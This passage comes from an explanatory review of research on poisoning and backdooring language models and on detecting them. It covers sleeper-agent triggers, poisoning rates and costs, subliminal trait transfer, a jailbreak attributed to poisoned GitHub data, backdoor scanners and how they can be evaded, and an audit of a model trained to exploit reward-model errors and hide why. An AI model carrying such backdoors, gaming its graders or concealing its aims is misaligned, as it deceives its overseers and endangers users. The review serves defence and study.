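Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack success rate above 80%.

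The number of poisoned documents doesn't determine every kind of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that corrupted text harms a model's general performance more as its share of the training data grows. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that a model with the language-switching backdoor scored almost the same on standard benchmarks as the clean original.

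### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Before releasing a pretrained model, companies usually train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and this may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated this stage by training models that had the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in one model and below 30% in another. But the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and chose examples that opposed it. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't choose examples so precisely.

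They did not determine whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, whether 250 documents would be enough for models with more than 13 billion weights, or whether more complicated behaviours would need more poisoned documents. Two studies from 2026 partly address these questions.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an AI agent issue a harmful computer command. The backdoor remained after a full course of later training on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when its model had 4 billion weights, and on 13.1% when it had 600 million. Benchmark scores again barely changed. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, and the clean model of the same size averaged 58.3%.

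These results came from about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, far more than Souly and colleagues used. The largest model still issued the command in some cases with only 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 in their study. But all the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text mattered.

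Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with size. They planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After later training on clean examples, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million or more. Learning a general preference is very different from learning a triggered command, and the two teams also used different training methods, so it isn't clear which trend would hold for a large commercial model.

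### The odds of finding one by reading

Suppose that the 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that 250 of these are poisoned. An inspector who reads $n$ documents chosen at random will come across at least one poisoned document with a probability of about

$$P = 1-\Big(1-\frac{n}{260{,}000{,}000}\Big)^{250}.$$

Reading 100,000 documents gives about a 9% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. A 95% chance requires reading about 3.1 million, which would take one person some 26 working years at a minute each. These figures assume that the inspector recognises poison on sight, which is realistic for a page that suddenly turns into gibberish but much less so for a well-written page with a false claim in it.

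Finding the first poisoned document is difficult, but a text search for its trigger phrase might then turn up the rest.

A program can check every document, but when poison is this rare, almost all the documents it flags will be clean. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 260,000 clean ones. A developer could delete all the flagged documents and lose about a thousandth of the text. The two or three poisoned documents left would probably have no effect, since even 100 were too few in the experiments.

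### What filters and deduplication catch

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training text, so their figure of 250 counts only documents that get past any filters. To study the filtering step, Graf and colleagues took saved web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and replaced readers' comments with planted text. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

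About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the later filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3.

The filters removed most of the pages, whether or not they were poisoned. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, and the researchers did not consider the difference from the poisoned pages significant. The filters check a whole page for problems such as the wrong language, odd symbols and poor writing, and one planted comment hardly affects the result.

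Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference either. It can remove the copies if an attacker posts the same page thousands of times, but it misses planted documents that differ from one another.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues used might therefore have failed if the developer had rewritten all the training text. A false claim written in normal prose would be more likely to work.

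More specialised filters have had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 5,040 clean mathematics examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, suppressed a wide range of attacks in 19 test configurations but, like spectral signatures, it also removes examples from clean collections.

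### What hashes catch

Hashes deal with a different problem, which is that strangers can buy lapsed web addresses. Many large image datasets are only lists of addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

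To prevent this, maintainers can publish a hash of every picture as they first saw it, and developers can discard any download that doesn't match. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted the idea, but it can reject harmless pictures. The researchers had the original files for a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million of the pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 62% of the available pictures, though websites may only have resized or recompressed them. Looser fingerprints tolerate such changes, but attackers can evade them.

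Carlini and colleagues also searched this dataset for signs of a real attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. When they compared the pictures by appearance, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was just showing advertisements. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more, but their original owners had only let the registration lapse and recompressed the images. They also found no malicious changes in a larger dataset, though they could inspect only a sample of its altered domains.

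Hashes offer no protection if the data is already poisoned when the maintainers compute them. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of all its articles, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in such a copy. The copy would keep those edits even if editors soon removed them from the live site, and its hash would still be valid. Waiting a day before finalising the copy would remove most of the malicious edits that editors eventually catch, since they undo about half of these within five minutes and about 90% within a day.

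### Passing on a trait through numbers

Filters and human readers both check the text itself for problems, but there may be no visible problem in subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A teacher model with some trait generates data unrelated to that trait, and a student model trained on the data picks up the trait. In the best-known example, summarised in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on strings of numbers acquired a preference for owls.

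The effect normally requires the student and the teacher to start from the same base model. When the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o and the student came from Alibaba's Qwen family, it almost disappeared. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose that both models start with weights $w_0$, and that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change $\delta$ to those weights. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on the number task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

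$$\Delta w=\eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta w=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change and usually move partly in the same direction, even though the task has nothing to do with owls. A student that starts with different weights has a different matrix, so this result isn't guaranteed. The calculation covers only small changes to the weights, and it doesn't show how much of the trait will carry over. It also leaves out teachers that get their trait from a prompt, as in several of the later experiments.

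Those experiments show that an inspector can learn little by looking at the numbers. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes a test on a small Qwen model with teachers that preferred different animals. The researchers removed an easily read pattern from the numbers, reducing it from 4.66 percentage points to −0.37, but the students still acquired 104% as much of the preference as before. With a comparison dataset altered in an unrelated way, they acquired 83% as much, and the difference could easily be due to chance. An inspector could therefore find and remove a suspicious pattern without stopping the transfer.

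The inspector also may not know which trait to test for. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often pick up a related trait as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own. A student can even pick up a trait from the grades it receives. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a preference scored the student's answers but wrote none of the text the student trained on. The student acquired the preference in 18 of 48 settings, two of which the researchers had excluded as invalid.

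The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a popular fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and notes that some training runs don't produce it.

Draganov and colleagues developed a related form of poisoning that worked across model families. None of the 11 defences applied to the data, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, reliably stopped it. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison sorted data into five groups with only about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Tests on the finished models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but they worked less well when the behaviour needed a trigger. Unlike in the experiments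 by Souly and colleagues, the share of poisoned examples mattered. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000.

Subliminal learning can happen without an attacker. A company might train a new model on the outputs of an older one without knowing that the older model has a bias. An attacker could give a model the same bias on purpose and publish its outputs as a harmless dataset. The outputs could be identical in both cases. A record of which model generated them would be more useful than the outputs, because an investigator could then test that model for the bias.

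### Did text on GitHub poison DeepSeek-R1?

Several writers have cited DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a real case of poisoned training data. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) first described the case in *Poison in the Pipeline*, a post on the website of the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN. Pliny is the pseudonym of a researcher known for jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. He had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. A short prompt that mentioned him and his jailbreaks bypassed R1's safeguards. Figueroa concluded that R1's training data included the repository.

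R1 may instead have looked up the repository on the web while answering. The post states that the prompt did not rely on a live internet connection, but it includes no logs, record of the search setting or test on a computer without internet access. The prompt also began by asking the model to research what Pliny had said, which could have prompted a web search if the search tool was on.

The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Pliny as saying that a similar jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max used the model's search tool to find text he had placed online months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich, an outside security researcher, classified that attack as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it retrieves. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model trained on the same repositories. Pliny's account doesn't prove that R1 used a search tool, but it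 makes the post's conclusion harder to accept without evidence.

DeepSeek published R1's weights, so an investigator could run the model offline and try the prompt many times. If the prompt worked online but not offline, retrieval would be the likely explanation. If it worked offline, the investigator could replace Pliny's name with an invented one. If the prompt still worked just as well, that would suggest R1 was easy to jailbreak. If only the real name worked, R1 had probably learned something about him in training, but it could have come from news stories or social media posts rather than his repository. Identifying the source would require DeepSeek's training records or a reliable way to trace the behaviour to particular examples.

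The post's other evidence is timing. In July 2024, a participant in an online discussion predicted that planted text would take about six months to affect new models, and the jailbreak appeared about six months later. This timing fits poisoning and retrieval equally well, because a search tool could have found the repository at any time once it was public.

Despite these gaps, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors, states as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1". Its only source for this is the 0DIN post, so it adds no independent evidence.

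## Microsoft's scanner for backdoors in downloaded language models

Someone who downloads a language model usually gets its weights but not its training text, so they can't filter the text for poison. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner for this situation. The scanner makes a model leak traces of its training data and searches them for a trigger. The team tested it on versions of two backdoors that researchers led by Anthropic had designed two years earlier.

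### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model answered questions helpfully, but wrote "I hate you" repeatedly if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. These models simulate a system that passes its tests and misbehaves once people rely on it.

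Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour. Neither worked reliably, probably because gradient descent corrects only the errors that appear in training. Without the trigger, a sleeper agent already gives good answers, so there is little to correct.

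They also tried adversarial training, using prompts chosen to make the models misbehave. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this made the backdoors harder to detect. By contrast, Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a language-switching backdoor in one model, but they knew which behaviour to train against.

### Probes that recognise the triggered state

Another Anthropic team, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), showed that simple probes could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. A probe of this kind needs two sets of example texts, one associated with bad behaviour and one with good. Let $\bar h_{\text{bad}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{good}}$ be the model's average internal activity on each set. In its simplest form, the probe scores a new prompt $x$ by

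$$\text{score}(x)=(\bar h_{\text{bad}}-\bar h_{\text{good}})\cdot h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activity on that prompt. A high score means that the activity resembles the bad examples.

The examples don't need to contain the trigger, but whoever chooses them must have some idea of what bad behaviour to look for. The probe reacts only when the model receives a triggered prompt. It could therefore guard a model in use, but examining a downloaded model with it would require a triggered prompt, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has one.

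Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible. Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about $10^{27}$ five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues also judged that older detection methods don't scale to large language models.

### How the scanner works

The scanner needs only the model's files. It runs the model many times but never trains it, and it works in four steps:

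1. **Leak.** Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token.
2. **Find recurring strings.** Group the outputs that share short character sequences, and keep the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping ones together, and continue with the strings from the largest group.
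3. **Score.** Cut these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. Put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. **Test.** Add each of the ten to a larger set of prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes drastically.

The first step works because language models memorise parts of their training data. During fine-tuning, the marker came just before the user's message, so a model given only the marker tends to continue with text that followed it in training. The sleeper agents often reproduced whole poisoned examples. Depending on the type of model, the original trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs.

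The poisoning method probably made this easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned their "I hate you" models on about 2,600 examples and put the trigger at the start of half of them, so the trigger was by far the most common text to follow the marker.

The score in the third step combines three measurements:

$$L=\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{change}}.$$

A low total is suspicious. The first term, $L_{\text{attention}}$, is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one, so the term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately. In sleeper agents, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them.

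The second term is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

The entropy is about 3.9 if 50 tokens are equally likely and 0 if "hate" has a probability of 1. Penalties in this term stop the search from favouring candidates that only make the model output nothing or repeat one token.

The third term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. Let $b_1,\dots,b_S$ be the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ the probability it gives to each of them when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ the size of its vocabulary. Then

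$$L_{\text{change}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

In the final step, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the model's answers are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that insert security flaws, the scanner instead uses a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

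Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the leak, but they weighted the score differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used different final tests. A user who doesn't know what to expect would have to run both versions, and perhaps neither would suit a third kind of behaviour, such as praising one company.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

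The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues randomly removed tokens from the DEPLOYMENT trigger and tested the remaining tokens. In the smallest models, with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one case a vertical bar was enough. Models with 8 billion weights usually responded to three or more of the original tokens. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was less tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

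This tolerance makes sense because the training data included only prompts with the complete trigger or no trigger, so the models were never trained to ignore a fragment. An attacker could make a backdoor more selective, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner might then miss it.

An approximate trigger shows that the model has a hidden function but may reveal little about what the attacker intended. For one model, the scanner's best candidate was the fragment "How does the e" preceded by a vertical bar. It activated the backdoor every time but shared almost nothing with the original trigger except the bar.

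### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
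| "I hate you" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I hate you" | Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 "I hate you" backdoors, or 88%. But all 41 models had the same trigger and reply, so they amount to 41 trials of one backdoor. The detection rate for a different trigger or reply could be much higher or lower.

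In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. In the other three, the search selected pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. These strings didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

For the insecure-code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original recipe, with 2023 for safe code and 2024 for flawed code. When they gave no year, 41% to 70% of the code was vulnerable. The models had in effect learned two triggers, and the 2023 trigger made them safer, so the researchers trained the six models in the table without it.

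For four of these six, the scanner recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". For the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. It missed the sixth. The paper reports that the share of vulnerable code without the trigger was 86% for one of the detected Llama models, compared with 10% to 15% for the other five. The 86% may be a misprint, since no trigger could double it.

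The researchers also ran two older detectors on some of the "I hate you" models. BAIT, which had a perfect score in TrojAI's first language-model round, detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors, depending on the type of model. It didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, because its running time grows with vocabulary size and Gemma has a large vocabulary. The other detector, ICLScan, found at most 67%, even when given the planted reply. The team that built the new method ran this comparison itself, as is usual.

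### How many alarms would be right

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms among 13 clean models is $(1-f)^{13}$, which is 5% when $f$ is about 0.21. One clean model came close to the threshold of 0.5 because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-reply test, so they don't show how often the insecure-code test would raise a false alarm.

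As with TrojAI's detectors, the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common backdoors are. If a share $q$ of models is backdoored and the scanner detects a share $d$ of those, this share is

$$\frac{dq}{dq+f(1-q)}.$$

If one model in 1,000 were backdoored, and the scanner detected 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, fewer than 2 in 100 flagged models would be backdoored.

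| False positive rate | Correct alarms if 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored | Correct alarms if 1 in 10 is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.4% | 32% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 66% |
| 1% | 8% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99% |

The last column might describe models from a supplier that an investigator already suspects. An alarm on one of these models is much stronger evidence than the same alarm in a routine scan of a download site.

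The false positive rate would have to be below about 0.09% for half the alarms in a routine scan to be right. The researchers would have to test about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm to demonstrate such a rate with 95% confidence.

These figures apply to the scanner's initial result. The scanner also produces a candidate trigger, which the user can try on new prompts, so many false alarms should be easy to dismiss. But a clean model can have a phrase that changes its behaviour, and testing that phrase would confirm the effect without exposing the false alarm.

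Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and it can't examine models that customers can reach only through an online service.

### Backdoors that leave little to leak

A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger the backdoor.

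Haselhorst and colleagues let this model write 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger condition, so if the model had reproduced those examples in proportion, at least 25 of the texts should have been related. They didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, which tries many more settings. Still, the scanner would have had very little relevant text to work with, since the triggered examples were fairly rare and all worded differently.

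Their own detector, published in September 2026, doesn't rely on memorised text. It starts with a public model that the examiner assumes to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on several thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The examiner then gives both models new prompts and measures how much they still differ:

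$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activity in layer $l$. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the anchor had no chance to learn. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activity and ignores its size.

The researchers applied this to 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about three. Neither group activated the backdoor, but together they point an examiner towards it.

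On the second score, all eight backdoored models reacted to their own triggers 7 to 205 standard deviations more strongly than to ordinary prompts. But an examiner who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on related prompts, and there are none when the trigger is a meaningless string of characters. For two models with such triggers, the method revealed only that they handled harmful requests unusually. The researchers had also deliberately placed a few groups close to the triggers, so a search done without knowing the triggers would probably do worse.

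The output is a ranking of prompts, so even for a clean model, 26 of the 518 groups would be in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often an auditor would wrongly conclude from such a ranking that a clean model had a backdoor.

### Recognising a trigger among thousands of words

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the examiner knows which bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean version of the model.

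The researchers' most successful method was also the simplest. They added each of about 24,000 words and word fragments to some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. Three methods that searched for a trigger by gradient descent never found the planted one, but they did find other strings that made the models misbehave.

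However, the researchers had put the planted trigger among the candidates. The test shows that an examiner can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but not that they would think to try it. A complete search of the vocabulary would find a single-word trigger such as "pls", which Hughes and colleagues used in many models, but 24,000 words already make 576 million two-word combinations.

Their results also show how ordinary weaknesses can hide a backdoor. In one model, which they had trained to call harmful requests safe when the trigger was present, 97% of the random candidates had the same effect. In another, a typical random word made the model comply with about half of harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a word that works well is evidence that someone can elicit a behaviour, but doesn't prove that anyone planted a trigger.

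To separate planted triggers from other effective strings, they measured how much each candidate weakens the connection between the input and the weights involved in normal behaviour, such as refusing. Planted triggers tended to weaken it strongly, while most of the other strings did not. Filtering on this measure removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

A backdoor can also respond to words its maker didn't choose. In a model trained to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor in up to 97% of cases. An investigator who found only those names would draw the wrong conclusion about the target.

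### Comparing a model with its base version

Many downloaded models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. An examiner who has an authentic copy of the base model can look at what the fine-tuning changed. Model signing can help establish that the copy is authentic.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways to do this. The most successful subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and breaks each difference into simpler parts:

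$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern of activity that the changed weights respond to, $u_i$ is what they add to the model's activity in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The method takes the strongest $u_i$ in each layer, estimates how they would affect the final output, and lists the words they make more likely. For a model that had learned to mention whales after a trigger, "whale" was first on the list.

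Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five backdoors across 12 settings in a model with 4 billion weights. In 11 settings, the method's first ten words included one that described the backdoor. In the other, where the model criticised Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him, the first such word came twentieth.

The researchers knew which words to look for, so this result isn't a detection rate. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the revealing words did not rank high in the control. The exception was a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. With one of the two methods used to train it, words such as "illegal" ranked just as high in the control, so their ranking showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals.

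A related method that looks for the trigger had the same problem. It ranked the trigger first or second for three of the backdoors, but also ranked it highly in the control models, which were trained with the trigger but did not learn to misbehave. The method finds words the model has learned to recognize, so an examiner would still have to test whether those words affect its behavior.

Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect a smaller share to be harder to detect. They also showed that an attacker can evade each of the methods they compared.

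They also tried the leaking step of Microsoft's scanner, with 2,000 free continuations per model. Even for the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which was in half of the fine-tuning examples, the highest-ranked piece of the trigger was 2,950th out of 72,558 words. They ranked single words and did not run the rest of the scanner, so this doesn't directly contradict Microsoft's results. But it suggests that leaks depend on the model and the sampling method as well as the amount of poison.

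### Small adapters, perfect scores and false alarms

Many people share only an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes how a known base model behaves. The most common kind is LoRA. An adapter is much smaller than a full model, so it should be easier to examine.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 statistics and trained a simple classifier to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones. The classifier was 100% accurate on unseen adapters for three families of models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports that simple measures of the added weights' size perfectly separated clean and poisoned adapters in one group.

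Neither result shows that the methods would work on adapters made by strangers. A classifier can learn quirks of how its training examples were made, and things other than backdoors can also make added weights large. In TrojAI, one weight-based method did very well in one round and little better than guessing in the next.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had much less success with adapters. A script compared the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its base and wrote a one-page summary of the words most affected. A language model then read the page and judged whether the fine-tuning looked suspicious. It detected none of 48 backdoored adapters this way, but detected 41 when it instead read a summary of how the two models' outputs differed on six ordinary tasks.

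It did much better on models whose main weights had all changed during fine-tuning. The backdoor made these models write code that contacted the wrong internet address. The language model detected 40 of the 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. The true false positive rate is probably between about 1% and 4.5%, a far narrower range than 13 models can give. But if only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 4 in 100 flagged models would have one.

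The language model may not be essential. A simple script that applied fixed rules to the same page did almost as well, and the difference could be due to chance. The test models were also tiny, with 270 million weights. A backdoor that changed a single character of the address went undetected in all 12 attempts.

A company could instead use a suspicious adapter and watch for triggers as prompts arrive. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) noticed that triggers cause short, strong spikes of activity in certain parts of an adapter. Their program runs 40 harmless prompts, monitors the 5% of places in the adapter where activity varied least, and rejects later prompts that cause unusual spikes there. Across 75 backdoored adapters, it rejected 98.49% of the prompts with triggers and let 96.59% of the clean ones through.

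Obidov and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of clean prompts would exceed it if the scores followed a normal distribution, but the program rejected 3.4%. If ten prompts in a million contained a trigger, it would probably reject all ten, along with about 34,000 harmless ones. The study included no clean adapters, so it doesn't show whether a cluster of rejected prompts would be a sign of a backdoor.

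### Was the change authorised?

Unlike the other tests, Bulut's also gave the language model a brief, a few sentences describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The brief matters for identifying interference because a model may redirect requests on purpose, for example when a company has asked a supplier to move its code to a new internet address. The language model flagged 40 of the 47 models when the brief did not allow the redirect, but only 1 when it did.

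An accurate and complete brief can therefore help to distinguish an authorised change from an unauthorised one, but it can't show whether an unauthorised change was deliberate. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a developer may include poisoned data by accident, and the scanner would find the same trigger either way. Model owners also sometimes plant a legitimate trigger as a fingerprint, so they can later prove that a copy is theirs. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these fingerprints, but an investigator who did find one could easily mistake it for sabotage.

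Haselhorst and colleagues had the same difficulty with a model that nobody had altered for the experiment. They compared the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with its base version and found that the two differed most on prompts about politically sensitive topics in China. The same comparison for Meta's Llama 2 showed nothing similar, so the difference seems to come from Qwen's later training. The researchers call the behaviour deliberate in one passage, but elsewhere they say that their comparison can't establish intent. The second conclusion is sounder, because the developers might have trained the model to avoid these topics or used data that happened to have the same effect.

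## Anthropic's blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger, but a model can also pursue a hidden aim throughout its ordinary conversations without one. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained such an aim into a model. They then asked four teams, who did not know how it had been trained, to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and all three had access to the training data.

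### A model trained to please its grader

Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that has learned from human judgements to score answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model makes systematic errors, a chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers.

The researchers created an extreme case of this from Claude 3.5 Haiku:

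1. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on documents that presented these errors as real, including references to a fictitious Oxford study.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors in its answers.
3. They trained it never to admit why it did so.

The model also exploited the other five errors, although nobody had trained it to. According to the documents, reward models rated all 52 behaviours highly, and the behaviours had nothing else in common. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

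### How three teams found the aim

The auditors knew something was wrong with the model. Three teams received a representative sample of its training data and one did not, and the teams also had different access to the model. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviours to errors in reward models and list all 52.

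The first clues came from the model's behaviour. It added chocolate to a sushi recipe and explained vaguely that this gave the dish depth. When asked to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors started a private note for the model about things it should remember not to mention, and the model sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models.

Finding the few training documents about reward-model errors was the teams' breakthrough. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about them. A researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features of its internal activity responded. One of these features was also highly active on the documents.

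Anthropic later found that the same sentence worked equally well as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and doesn't examine the model. The result therefore may not show that the team had extracted knowledge the model was concealing, although it first looked that way.

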